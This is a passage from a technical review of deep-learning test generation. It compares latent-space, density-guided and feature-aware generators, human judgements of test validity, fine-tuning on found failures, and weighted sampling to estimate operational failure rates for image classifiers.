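SINVAD (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) is a simple latent-space method that encodes a real image, adds a random number to one coordinate of the latent vector and decodes the result. The search favours changes that make a misclassification more likely or, in another version, changes that increase surprise. The manifold-based generation of Byun and colleagues also takes its tests from a latent space. The manifold is the small part of pixel space that contains meaningful images.

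A step in latent space can change the digit itself, and a search for failures rewards such steps. Suppose a search starts from a 7 and rewards images that the network classifies as a 1. Within a small norm ball around the original image, the search can succeed only by finding a flaw in the network, but in latent space it can also succeed by generating an actual 1. The network then classifies the image correctly, but the tool records a failure because the expected label is still 7.

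CIT4DNN, which Dola and three colleagues published in 2024, searches for diverse and rare inputs. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, outline how it works:

1. Divide the continuous latent space into factors, each with a limited number of levels.
2. Choose latent vectors so that every combination of levels of any *t* factors appears in at least one test. Testers of ordinary software call this *t*-way combinatorial coverage.
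3. Decode the vectors into images.
4. Run two networks on each image and record a failure if they disagree.

An example shows how much this kind of coverage differs from seeking density. Suppose a latent space has eight dimensions, each with a standard Gaussian distribution, and the testers cut each into three bands: below −2, from −2 to 2, and above 2. The bands form 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations across all eight dimensions. With *t* = 2, the tests only have to cover the nine combinations for each of the 28 pairs of dimensions, 252 in all. Fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can do that, because each test covers 28 combinations.

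A random draw from the same distribution has all eight coordinates in the middle band 69 percent of the time, but the pairwise tests might not include any such image. They cover cases such as two particular coordinates both above 2, which a random draw produces about once in 1,900 attempts.

Other things being equal, HDA's ranking favours seeds near the middle. Each rare combination in this example adds little to λ, the failure probability per input, but 31 percent of all draws have at least one coordinate in an outer band. If a network fails often on such inputs, they could account for most of its unreliability, and a tester who ranks seeds by density might never test them. Testers who use CIT4DNN would test them, but to learn how much the failures contribute to λ, they would have to weight each failure by the probability of its combination in use.

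### Filtering, latent sampling and HDA testing compared

Huang and colleagues compared HDA testing with Dola's filtering method and with random sampling from the latent space of their own VAE. They used 100 seeds from each of two datasets:

| Dataset | Method | Density | Valid failures | Average perturbation | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Filtering | 0.0018 | 22.5% | 0.917 | 3.46 |
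| MNIST | Latent sampling | 0.0032 | 98.5% | 0.558 | 0.158 |
| MNIST | HDA | 0.0292 | 99.3% | 0.076 | 0.042 |
| SVHN | Filtering | 0.0026 | 11.3% | 0.811 | 125 |
| SVHN | Latent sampling | 0.0034 | 100% | 0.252 | 112 |
| SVHN | HDA | 0.0132 | 100% | 0.029 | 91 |

HDA testing does best or ties for best in every column. Huang and colleagues conclude that it finds more valid failures, with higher density and labels that are not in doubt.

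Their worry about labels is reasonable. Latent sampling moves MNIST images by 0.558 on average, more than half the separation of 0.737 between different digits, so an altered 7 may end up closer to a real 1 than to its seed. With filtering, the images move further than the full separation. Huang and colleagues show one latent sample that started from a 7 but looks like a 1, and another that is hard to read as any digit.

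However, a large perturbation can leave the label unchanged, as the example of the shifted 7 showed. Testers can't assume that it does, so someone has to look at the image.

The filtering method's perturbations are also hard to reconcile with its settings. Ten steps of 2/255 would normally change no pixel by more than 0.078, less than a tenth of the distance in the table. Its steps evidently had no such limit per pixel, while HDA's search had to stay within 0.1 on MNIST, so the comparison partly reflects HDA's tighter limit.

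The validity column is weaker evidence than it looks. Huang and colleagues scored validity with the validator from Dola's filter, which is a VAE trained on the same kind of data. Latent sampling produces its images with a VAE decoder, and one VAE can usually reconstruct another's output well. HDA's images are almost copies of real ones, and a VAE tends to ignore faint pixel noise. Both methods would therefore pass this check even if people couldn't name the digit in some of the images. For filtering, 22.5 percent is the share of failures that pass the method's own threshold. A tester would discard the rest, so the method needs between four and five failures for each one it keeps.

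The density column could also be misleading. On MNIST, latent samples have an average density of 0.0032, close to the 0.0034 of the randomly chosen test images in the earlier seed experiment. This is about the density that random draws from the operational profile should have, although Huang and colleagues treat it as poor performance. A method whose tests are nine times as dense as a random draw is oversampling the centre of the distribution.

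### What people see in the images

Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge the output of five test generators. Besides SINVAD, they tested these four:

- DLFuzz adds noise to pixels.
- DeepXplore changes the lighting or adds patches.
- Feature Perturbations alters the early layers of a GAN's generator.
- DeepJanus redraws a digit as curves and moves their control points.

Each tool produced 100 misclassified images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, always starting from a 5. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, starting from a pizza. In total, 220 people recruited through a crowdsourcing site took part. Two of them looked at each image and either chose a class or said that the image was outside the domain. Riccio and Tonella dropped the images on which the two disagreed about validity. For the digits, the results were:

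| Generator | MNIST, valid | MNIST, label kept | SVHN, valid | SVHN, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% |
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| SINVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% |

The "label kept" columns count only valid images. SINVAD's results for house numbers show how much validity and label preservation can differ. Both automated validators accepted all 100 of its images. The two assessors agreed about the validity of 74 and judged 67 valid, but only about six of those 67 still showed a 5. In most of the others, SINVAD had drawn a different digit, so the network's "wrong" answer may well have been right.

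Some of the lost labels may be the assessors' mistakes. House numbers at this resolution are hard to read, and even DLFuzz, which makes only slight changes, kept the label in 50 percent of its valid images. Riccio and Tonella didn't ask people to label the original photographs, so nobody knows how often the assessors would have misread those. But misreading can't explain the gap between DLFuzz's 50 percent and SINVAD's 9 percent.

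The study also found that Dola's filter and SelfOracle agreed with people 78 percent of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But people accepted most of the images, so a validator that accepted everything would have agreed with them 88 percent of the time, averaged in the same way.

Adding up the counts for all the generators and datasets makes the problem clearer:

| Validator | Rejected, of 819 images that people judged valid | Rejected, of 95 images that people judged invalid |
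|---|---|---|
| Dola's filter | 216 | 40 |
| SelfOracle | 107 | 29 |

Dola's filter missed more than half of the invalid images, and SelfOracle missed more than two thirds. Most of the invalid images they caught were house numbers that DeepJanus had redrawn in black and white. The assessors agreed on 76 of these redrawn images, and Dola's filter rejected all of them, including 46 that people could read. On MNIST, neither validator rejected any of the 19 images that people judged invalid. DeepXplore had produced 18 of them, and its lighting change sometimes turned a digit almost completely white or black. Blank images may pass because they are easy to reconstruct.

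According to Riccio and Tonella, the mismatch arises because people judge whether an image means something in the task, while the validators measure whether it resembles the training data. MNIST digits have pure black backgrounds, so a little grey was enough for a validator to reject a readable digit. ImageNet photographs, by contrast, contain so many kinds of texture that the VAEs could reconstruct almost anything, and the validators accepted every image, including some from SINVAD that people saw as meaningless patchworks.

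### Autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models

In Riccio and Tonella's study, the tools differed in both generative model and search method. Maryam and colleagues kept the search fixed and changed the model. For each of five tasks, they generated 100 starting images with a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model, and discarded those the classifier got wrong. A genetic algorithm then altered the latent vectors, with 25 candidates per round and at most 250 rounds. It maximised the same loss J that HDA's search uses, and stopped at the first failure. To avoid unrealistic images, it kept every latent value within the range seen in training.

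The 364 human assessors worked in pairs, as in the earlier study. With the larger of two step sizes, the counts were as follows. Each cell gives the failures found, the valid ones among them, and the valid ones that kept their label:

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| SVHN | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
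| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

The search found 1,104 failures, one for almost every usable seed. People judged 687 of these images valid, and 363 of those 687 still showed the expected class. If a team reported all 1,104 as failures of the network, about two thirds of the reports would be wrong or doubtful.

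The best model depends on the task. GANs preserved labels most often on the two digit datasets, and diffusion models did on the photographs. Diffusion models are far slower. Based on the average times Maryam and colleagues report, producing a CIFAR-10 failure takes about 11 minutes with the diffusion model and about one second with the GAN, if the model generates one image at a time. But someone has to inspect about 14 GAN failures to find one that is valid and correctly labelled, compared with two or three from the diffusion model. The diffusion model may therefore be cheaper if people's time costs more than computing.

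Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps reduce validity or change more labels. Across all tasks, 38 percent of failures were valid and kept their label with small steps, compared with 33 percent with large steps. The difference was much bigger in some cases, such as the diffusion model on SVHN, where small steps led to 15 such failures and large steps to four, although large steps caused more misclassifications.

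Neither study included HDA testing. Its small radius probably keeps the label correct in most cases, but the evidence for this comes from distances between images, not from people looking at its failures.

### Generators from 2026

Recent generators give testers more control over where in latent space they look. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, study truncation, which pulls a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

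w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the vector unchanged, while ψ = 0.6 moves every coordinate 40 percent of the way to the average, making the images more typical but less varied. To produce valid images near a decision boundary, one of the searches then blends the truncated vector with one from another class until the classifier's prediction changes.

Two annotators judged 25 such images for each setting. On MNIST, they accepted 11 without truncation, 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, the number rose from 13 without truncation to 17 at ψ = 0.6. With so few images, the best setting is uncertain, but moderate truncation seems to help on MNIST. The annotators judged whether each image was a valid example of its original class, so their answers cover both validity and the label. They could see what that class was, which may have made them more generous.

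The paper's other search skips the blending and lowers ψ until the classifier's answer changes. Of the 2026 methods, this one comes closest to looking for probable failures, since it finds images that the classifier gets wrong as they become more typical. Here, "typical" means close to the average of the generator's latent vectors, which may not match what the bank's customers write. On Fashion-MNIST, the search produced 25 failures from only 93 seeds, and the annotators accepted all 25.

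Duan and colleagues look for diverse failures close to a seed, in the regions between classes. Their tool, LATTE, uses a VAE that builds each latent code from a fixed list of codewords. It encodes the seed and an "anchor", a real image of another class, and divides the line between the two codes into ten equal steps. By default it moves three steps from the seed, replaces the result with the nearest codewords and decodes them into a test. LATTE repeats this with many anchors so that the tests vary from the seed in many directions.

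When they tested pairs of networks with 10,000 generated images per method, the numbers of disagreements were:

| Dataset | SINVAD | CIT4DNN | LATTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 676 | 2,696 | 4,726 |
| SVHN | 738 | 2,463 | 4,991 |

These numbers are high partly because the images are so unlike those the networks would see in ordinary use. The two SVHN networks misclassify 3.8 and 4.4 percent of the normal test images. When the two disagree, at least one must be wrong, so they can disagree on at most 8.3 percent of those images. They disagree on 50 percent of LATTE's images and 25 percent of CIT4DNN's. Such images are useful for finding weaknesses, but a failure rate measured on them has no simple relation to λ.

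No one checked LATTE's images by hand. When LATTE tests a single network, it counts any change from the network's answer for the seed as a failure. If a 7 has been changed so much that it is now a 1, and the network correctly answers 1, that still counts as a failure. Duan and colleagues say they treat such changes as signs of unstable decisions rather than definite errors. They also show that LATTE's images stay closer to their seeds than those of two rival tools, as measured by features from a separate vision network. But a small distance between features doesn't guarantee the same label, especially after a step towards another class.

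Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, change one feature at a time. Their tool, DETECT, uses a GAN with 9,088 adjustable channels, many of which control something a person can name, such as the frame of a pair of glasses or the height of the eyebrows. It works like this:

1. Generate an image and use gradients to find the channels that most affect the network's output.
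2. Change each of these channels separately and keep those that reduce the network's confidence by a set amount, 40 percent in the experiments on irrelevant features.
3. Show the original, the altered image and a map of the differences to a vision-language model, an AI model that takes both images and text. It decides whether the change is relevant to the task.
4. If the change is relevant, adjust it until the image lies near the decision boundary, and have the vision-language model relabel the result. If it is irrelevant, keep the original label and record that the network relies on something it should ignore.

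DETECT therefore produces boundary inputs and evidence that a model relies on irrelevant features, but it doesn't look for probable inputs. The relabelling in its fourth step addresses the problem that ruined many of SINVAD's tests. Chen and colleagues compared several vision-language models' answers with those of 69 people, and nearly all the models relabelled images almost as reliably as people did. Judging whether a feature was relevant was harder.

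They tried the tool on two networks that detect glasses in photographs of faces, both more than 99 percent accurate. Of the channels that strongly affected the output, 65 percent were relevant in one network and 41 percent in the other. The second network reacted more to lighting and the width of the face, which its accuracy did not reveal.

A failure tied to a named feature is easier to weigh by frequency than one tied to a point in latent space. If DETECT showed that the digit reader depends on whether a 7 has a bar, the bank could estimate how often barred sevens occur in use by having a clerk count them on a few thousand forms. The generator can't supply that probability, and none of the three papers counts features this way.

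### In distribution and frequent in use

Researchers often call tests "in-distribution" when a generative model accepts or produces them. This means the tests resemble the training data, whereas λ depends on how often an input arrives. SelfOracle would accept nearly every kind of digit in the bank's training set. That includes the plain zeros that make up 40 percent of the bank's forms, but also a flourish that one customer uses once a year, so failures on it add almost nothing to λ.

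A validator can also reject valid inputs. If the bank buys a scanner that turns the white paper slightly grey, every digit it reads will differ from the training images. A validator trained on the old scans might reject the new ones, as validators did with readable digits on grey backgrounds in Riccio and Tonella's study. Filtering would then remove the most common inputs in operation from the tests.

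Random latent sampling can reflect how often inputs occur in use if the latent distribution matches the operational profile, for example after testers correct the class weights. Each sample then represents an equal share of use, so the proportion that fails estimates the failure probability for the generated images. This probability would differ from λ to the extent that the decoder leaves out details such as scanner noise. People would still have to label the samples. If a search favours images that make the network fail, the samples no longer reflect how often inputs occur in use.

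## Retraining on the failures found, and what it does to reliability

Finding failures helps users only once developers fix them. In deep learning, developers usually do this by fine-tuning, which means training the existing network a little longer on its original data plus the new failures. Huang and colleagues compared five test methods by how much fine-tuning on the failures each one found improved a network. This is their only experiment on whether HDA testing makes a network better; the others examine the failures themselves.

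### The fine-tuning experiment

They drew 10,000 seeds from the learned density and generated failures near them with each method. They then added 500, 5,000 or 50,000 of a method's failures to the training set and fine-tuned the network for ten epochs (passes through the data). For HDA testing, the 5,000 tests came from 1,000 seeds and the 50,000 from all 10,000, or five tests per seed.

To score the result, they searched near the same 10,000 seeds for a new set of adversarial examples, one per seed, all of which the original network got wrong. The robustness score is the share of this set, weighted by density, that the fine-tuned network gets right:

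| Method | MNIST, 500 tests | MNIST, 5,000 | MNIST, 50,000 | SVHN, 500 tests | SVHN, 5,000 | SVHN, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.3% | 84.1% | 90.5% | 46.4% | 72.9% | 70.1% |
| Coverage-guided | 36.7% | 48.9% | 71.1% | 16.2% | 38.6% | 56.6% |
| Filtering | 40.2% | 45.7% | 51.1% | 11.2% | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Latent sampling | 37.7% | 47.3% | 55.4% | 12.2% | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| HDA | 89.7% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 51.2% | 86.9% | 91.3% |

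HDA testing scores highest in every column. On MNIST, 500 HDA tests raise the score almost as much as 50,000 PGD tests. Huang and colleagues conclude that HDA testing improves robustness across the whole input distribution more than the other methods do.

### What the score measures

The original network scores zero because the evaluation set contains only examples it gets wrong. Almost any change to the network would therefore raise the score, including a few more epochs on the old data, but Huang and colleagues did not report that control. On MNIST, retraining on 500 tests gave scores between 37 and 40 percent whether the tests came from coverage-guided testing, filtering or latent sampling. These methods produce very different images, so much of the gain may come from the extra training alone.

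The set also favors HDA testing. Huang and colleagues chose the set's examples "according to local distribution", which in their method means changes too faint to notice, and HDA's search produces the same kind of example for fine-tuning. In the failures from filtering, the most changed pixel differs from the seed by more than 0.8 on average, so fine-tuning on them gives a network few examples of faint changes. Scoring every network on failures from all five methods would have been fairer.

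Still, the repairs evidently generalized well beyond the balls in which the search had found the failures. With 5,000 HDA tests, the network classified 97 percent of the scored examples correctly on MNIST and 87 percent on SVHN, although nine tenths of those examples lay near seeds that played no part in the fine-tuning.

With 50,000 tests, the seeds used for scoring are not separate from those used for training, since every scored seed also supplied five training examples. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues measured how much this can inflate a score. They applied six kinds of adversarial training to CIFAR-10 networks and attacked the networks with PGD. Accuracy under attack was 8 to 25 percentage points higher around training images than around new ones.

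Huang and colleagues also found the scored examples by attacking the original network, and did not search the fine-tuned network for new failures. On SVHN, HDA testing found failures near 96 percent of its selected seeds even after full adversarial training, so a network may get most of the old examples right while new failures remain close by.

The score is a poor measure of local robustness. A ball in which one image in a million fails has a local robustness of 99.9999 percent, but it counts as zero in the original network's score. The rise from 0 to 91 percent on SVHN therefore does not show how far the failure probability in use has dropped, and Huang and colleagues did not measure that probability.

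### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Before fine-tuning, the networks correctly labelled 98.73 percent of the MNIST test images and 94.86 percent of the SVHN test images. Accuracy fell to 98.21 and 80.60 percent after fine-tuning on 50,000 HDA tests, and to 96.90 and 63.81 percent after fine-tuning on PGD tests.

If the available data represent future inputs, as HDA testing assumes, the test set is a sample of the inputs a network will receive in use, and the error rate on it estimates λ. By that estimate, fine-tuning on HDA tests made the networks less reliable, whatever the number of tests used. On SVHN, the estimate rose from 5.1 percent to 6.1 percent with 500 tests, 11.3 percent with 5,000 and 19.4 percent with 50,000. On MNIST, it rose from 1.27 percent to between 1.48 and 1.79 percent.

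Huang and colleagues expect networks to lose some accuracy as they become more robust. They attribute HDA's smaller drop in accuracy to the low prediction loss of its failures, which a network can learn with minor adjustments. But the SVHN networks lost accuracy mostly on new images. On their training images, it fell only from 96.1 to 94.4 percent.

All five methods lost at least six points on SVHN once they used 5,000 tests, which suggests a shared cause, such as the fine-tuning schedule or the seeds. The paper describes the seeds as samples from existing images in one place and as synthesised in another. If the VAE generated them, many SVHN seeds may have had unreliable labels, because the VAE's four latent numbers contain almost no information about the digit. Training on wrong labels would lower accuracy whichever method produced the tests.

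Fine-tuning could still improve reliability if users send adversarial inputs that the test set lacks. Let s be the share of inputs in use that resemble the scored adversarial examples, and suppose the remaining inputs resemble the test set. For SVHN and 50,000 HDA tests, the failure probability is

- before fine-tuning: 0.0514(1 − s) + s
- after fine-tuning: 0.1940(1 − s) + 0.0874s

The original network fails on all adversarial inputs of this kind, so s has a coefficient of 1 in the first line. The fine-tuned network fails on 8.74 percent of them. The two lines are equal when 0.1426(1 − s) = 0.9126s, which gives s = 0.135. Fine-tuning therefore improves reliability only if more than 13.5 percent of inputs in use are adversarial in this way. In general, if accuracy falls by a and the robustness score is R, the threshold is a / (a + R).

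| Dataset and tests | Accuracy, HDA | Break-even, HDA | Accuracy, PGD | Break-even, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 | 98.52% | 0.23% | 97.64% | 2.3% |
| MNIST, 5,000 | 98.42% | 0.32% | 97.05% | 2.0% |
| MNIST, 50,000 | 98.21% | 0.52% | 96.90% | 2.0% |
| SVHN, 500 | 93.86% | 1.9% | 93.32% | 3.2% |
| SVHN, 5,000 | 88.67% | 6.7% | 81.43% | 15.6% |
| SVHN, 50,000 | 80.60% | 13.5% | 63.81% | 30.7% |

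HDA testing has a lower break-even share of adversarial inputs than PGD in every row, but that share grows with the number of tests on both datasets. On SVHN, increasing the number of HDA tests from 5,000 to 50,000 lowers accuracy by eight points and raises the robustness score by only four, so the additional tests are worthwhile only if at least about 65 percent of inputs are adversarial.

Coverage-guided testing has a much lower robustness score but looks better by this measure on MNIST. With 500 tests, it raised ordinary accuracy slightly, to 98.93 percent, so it has no break-even share. HDA testing gives a lower failure probability than coverage-guided testing only if more than about 0.8 percent of inputs are adversarial.

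### Failures near a seed and ordinary errors

Nobody has measured s, but the failing shares that Huang and colleagues estimated for their seeds give some idea of how often random noise would produce such inputs. They report logarithms without naming the base. The estimator comes from Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, who write its lower cutoff as exp(−250), so the logarithms are almost certainly natural. If they were to base 10, the failing shares would be smaller still. In plain numbers, they compare with ordinary test error as follows:

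| Dataset | Ordinary test error | Typical failing share, selected seeds | Typical failing share, random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.3% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 10²⁸ |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.3% | 29% | 1 in 3 million |
| SVHN | 5.1% | 0.026% | 1 in 10²³ |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.7% | 8.3% | 1 in a million |
| CelebA | 9.2% | 20% | 1 in 48 million |

Ordinary errors are about 200 times as common as failures from noise around a typical selected seed on SVHN, and about 50 million times as common on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, failures from noise around the selected seeds are more common than ordinary errors, but these seeds are the 100 that ranked highest for density and fragility. Huang and colleagues ran the fine-tuning experiment only on MNIST and SVHN, the two datasets where noise around a typical selected seed causes failures least often.

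These typical values can badly understate the average failing share, because Huang and colleagues averaged the logarithms. Suppose 90 balls each have a failing share of one in ten million and ten balls each have a share of 0.1. Averaging the logarithms gives a share of 0.0000004, but the true average is 0.01, 25,000 times as large. λ depends on the true average. For the selected SVHN seeds, given the reported figure and the estimator's cutoff at −70, the true average could be anywhere between 0.026 and 88 percent.

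By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' figure for CIFAR-10 is an average of the shares themselves. Uniform noise of the same size overturned 2.4 percent of the correct predictions in their normally trained network. That is more than 20,000 times the typical share for random seeds in the table, and the different network probably explains little of the gap. Only 5 percent of the correctly classified images had a failing share above 10 percent, but the balls around them must contain at least 47 percent of all the failures.

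This supports the idea behind HDA's seed selection, since a tester who could find those few fragile images would uncover much of the failure probability due to noise. But even if every input had such noise, the network's error would rise by only 2.2 percentage points, from 5.2 percent. Most of the errors would still be ordinary ones, which HDA testing doesn't look for.

Huang and colleagues could have run the same estimator on the fine-tuned networks. Webb and colleagues ran it at intervals while training an MNIST network to withstand changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The typical share of failures fell for noise of up to 0.2, but for noise of up to 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 epochs. The training therefore eventually made the network worse at handling larger changes, which a score based only on examples with small changes would not reveal.

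### Inputs that stop working after a repair

The model of delivered reliability in an earlier section assumes that fixes add no failures. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) uses the term negative flip for an input that the old network got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the numbers of positive and negative flips. SVHN has 26,032 test images, so the drop of 14.26 points after fine-tuning on 50,000 HDA tests means at least 3,700 negative flips, and more if there were any positive flips.

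The effect of retraining on users depends on which inputs the model starts or stops misclassifying. Suppose fine-tuning cuts the bank's error rate on barred sevens from 10 to 2 percent. Because barred sevens make up 3 percent of the digits, this lowers λ by 0.0024. If the error rate on plain zeros also rises from 1 to 1.6 percent, λ returns to its old value, since zeros make up 40 percent of the digits. On a test set with equal numbers of both, the average error rate would still fall from 5.5 to 1.8 percent.

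Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, tried to avoid negative flips altogether. They worked at Fujitsu with a network that sorts images of cars into seven classes. Their tool leaves most of the network unchanged and adjusts only the weights that strongly affect failing images but not passing ones. It searches for new values that repair failures, with a penalty for every passing image that the network then misclassifies. They tried 66 combinations of settings and ran each ten times.

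For partly hidden cars, the tool kept overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid breaking some images. For a group defined by front and back views, some settings broke none of the group's test images, though accuracy improved only slightly. A larger penalty reduced both the number of broken images and the number of repairs. Under the requirement that no image break in either the training or the test data, the tool repaired at most one image.

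Nakagawa and colleagues' search gives every repair the same value, so it favours images that are easy to fix or that resemble many others. They want future tools to account for the importance of each case. An operational profile could supply part of that weighting by counting each repair or break in proportion to how often the input occurs.

In *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025), fine-tuning networks on a mix of the original data and generated tests raised test accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. As a control, the researchers moved 1,000 ordinary images from the test set to the training set instead, and accuracy did not noticeably improve.

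*GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) includes the control missing from the HDA experiment. The researchers used generated images to retrain a network that labels terrain in images of Mars, and compared it with one trained for the same 100 extra epochs on only the original data. The generated images improved the median overlap between predicted and true areas on the standard test set by 0.05 to 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1. So retraining does not always reduce accuracy, although these images were not made with the faint pixel changes that HDA testing uses.

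An improved average can hide losses in individual classes. In *DILLEMA* (2025), retraining on the generated tests raised a similar overlap score on the original driving scenes from 85.3 to 88.8 percent. The score for pedestrians rose from 38 to 62 percent, while the scores for roads and vehicles fell slightly. Most people would accept that exchange because of the harm that missing a pedestrian can cause, even though pedestrians fill less of the image than the road does.

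The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* lists accuracy before and after retraining as the usual measure for classifiers, but some researchers evaluate retraining on the same kind of failure they trained on. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) reports accuracy on a held-out tenth of its adversarial inputs after retraining on a selection from the rest. This shows whether a network has learned to handle that type of input, but not whether it still handles everything else.

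*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tests whether easily computed indicators can predict which inputs a new version of a language model will get wrong after the old version got them right. The indicators include a model's confidence and how much the two versions' outputs differ, and none of them works in every setting. For now, the reliable way to find these inputs is to run both versions on labelled examples.

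### Measuring delivered reliability directly

Huang and colleagues leave to future work the last step of the loop that Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, which is to assess the retrained network's reliability. An experiment that includes this step would not have to be complicated. For the bank's digit reader, it could go like this:

1. Collect digits at random from real payment forms and have people label them. Divide them by customer, so that nobody's handwriting appears in both parts, and lock one part away.
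2. Give each test method the other part, the same network and the same budget for computing and labelling. Include plain operational testing among the methods.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on each method's failures, using the same schedule throughout, and repeat this several times because results vary between runs. Fine-tune another copy for equally long without any new failures.
4. Run the original network and all the fine-tuned ones on the locked digits, and count positive and negative flips.

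The estimated change in λ is the number of negative flips minus positive flips, divided by the number of locked digits. These digits contain the bank's mix of styles and its scanner's noise, so nobody has to guess the share of adversarial inputs or the local distribution.

Running both networks on the same digits also saves labels. Suppose fine-tuning lowers λ from 0.007 to 0.006 by repairing two digits in every thousand and breaking one. If errors are independent, about 23,500 labelled digits give an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement at the 5 percent significance level. The testers would need about 100,000 digits per network if they used a separate sample for each. Weighted sampling, the subject of the next section, may reduce these numbers further.

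The testers should repeat the experiment at several budgets, since the ranking of methods can reverse as testing continues. They would also need a separate check for rare failures that cause great harm, because a random sample of this size would contain few or none.

Researchers without a bank could run a version of this on SVHN. They would choose an uneven mix of digits and lighting conditions as the profile and draw the locked photographs from that mix. HDA testing would learn its density only from unlabelled photographs drawn from the same mix. Huang and colleagues have published their code and networks, so most of the work would be in the new scoring.

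## Selecting operational inputs so that failures also yield a reliability estimate

A random sample of real inputs gives an unbiased estimate of λ but few failures to repair. If the bank's digit reader fails on seven digits in a thousand, 200 labelled digits should contain only one or two failures. Some methods therefore select inputs from an unlabelled pool collected in use, without generating new images. They oversample suspicious inputs for people to label, then correct the estimate for the uneven selection.

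### Weighting each failure by its chance of selection

Let yᵢ be 1 if the network fails on input *i* of the pool and 0 if it does not. With N inputs in the pool, its failure rate is

θ = (y₁ + … + y_N) / N

The value of yᵢ is unknown until someone labels input *i*. If the testers select input *i* with probability πᵢ, they can estimate θ by summing yᵢ/πᵢ over the selected inputs and dividing by N.

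A failing input adds 1/πᵢ to the total with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds 1. The average total is therefore the number of failures in the pool, whatever selection probabilities the testers choose, as long as every failing input has a nonzero probability. HDA testing violates this condition because it keeps only the top k seeds. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for testers who divide the pool into groups and sample at random within each.

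Suppose the bank has a pool of 10,000 digits and a less accurate network than before. The network is unsure about 1,000 of the digits and misreads 20 percent of them. It misreads 1 percent of the other 9,000. The pool therefore contains 200 + 90 = 290 failures, and θ is 2.9 percent. The testers know which group each digit is in but not how often either group fails. They can label only 200 digits and choose 100 from each group.

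On average they find 20 failures among the suspicious digits and one among the ordinary ones. A plain random sample of 200 would contain about six. Dividing 21 by 200 gives a failure rate of 10.5 percent, which is far too high. But each suspicious digit had a 100 in 1,000 chance of selection, so a failure there counts as 10. Each ordinary digit had a 100 in 9,000 chance, so a failure there counts as 90. The corrected estimate is

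(20 × 10 + 1 × 90) / 10,000 = 0.029

The correction works on average, but the split between the groups determines how far a single estimate is likely to be off:

| Labels, suspicious / ordinary | Failures found | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain random sample | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| 62 / 138 | 13.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 / 100 | 21 | 1.0 |
| 180 / 20 | 36.2 | 2.0 |

The 62/138 split is the Neyman allocation, which minimises the estimate's error by giving each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. The even split is almost as precise and finds about 50 percent more failures. The 180/20 split finds still more, but each failure among the ordinary digits then counts as 450 digits in the estimate. About four times in five, the testers find no ordinary failures and estimate a failure rate of roughly 2 percent, and the rest of the time their estimate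 is 6.5 percent or more.

If the network's uncertainty were unrelated to its errors, the even split would find only about six failures, and its estimate would have a standard error of 1.5 points. The estimate would still be unbiased, but less precise than one from a simple random sample.

The weights also help developers decide what to repair. Ordinary digits account for 31 percent of the failures in the pool but only one of the 21 that the testers found, so developers who retrain on those 21 will mostly be working on suspicious digits. Adding up the weights for each type of input estimates how many of the pool's failures are of that type. If 12 of the suspicious failures are barred sevens, they represent about 120 failures in the pool, or 1.2 of the 2.9 percentage points. The experiments below count failures without these weights.

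### DeepEST

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) applied this kind of correction to neural networks in *Operation is the hardest teacher*. Their method, DeepEST, needs a signal of likely failure, and they tried four. The first was the network's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen class. The second and third were the distance-based and likelihood-based versions of surprise adequacy. The fourth, c(1 − d), roughly estimates the chance of a correct answer, where *c* is confidence and *d* is distance-based surprise scaled to run from 0 to 1.

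DeepEST draws inputs uniformly at random, without replacement, until the sample contains one past some threshold, such as a confidence below 0.7. After that, each draw has a 0.8 probability of being weighted towards inputs with a strong signal and a 0.2 probability of being uniformly random.

Under Guerriero and colleagues' definition of the weights in DeepEST, an input's weight depends only on its own signal once one selected input has passed the threshold. The labels never affect the next draw. They call the sampling adaptive and expect it to focus on clusters of failures, but it mostly selects inputs in proportion to how strongly their signals suggest a failure.

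At each step it estimates the number of failures in the pool as

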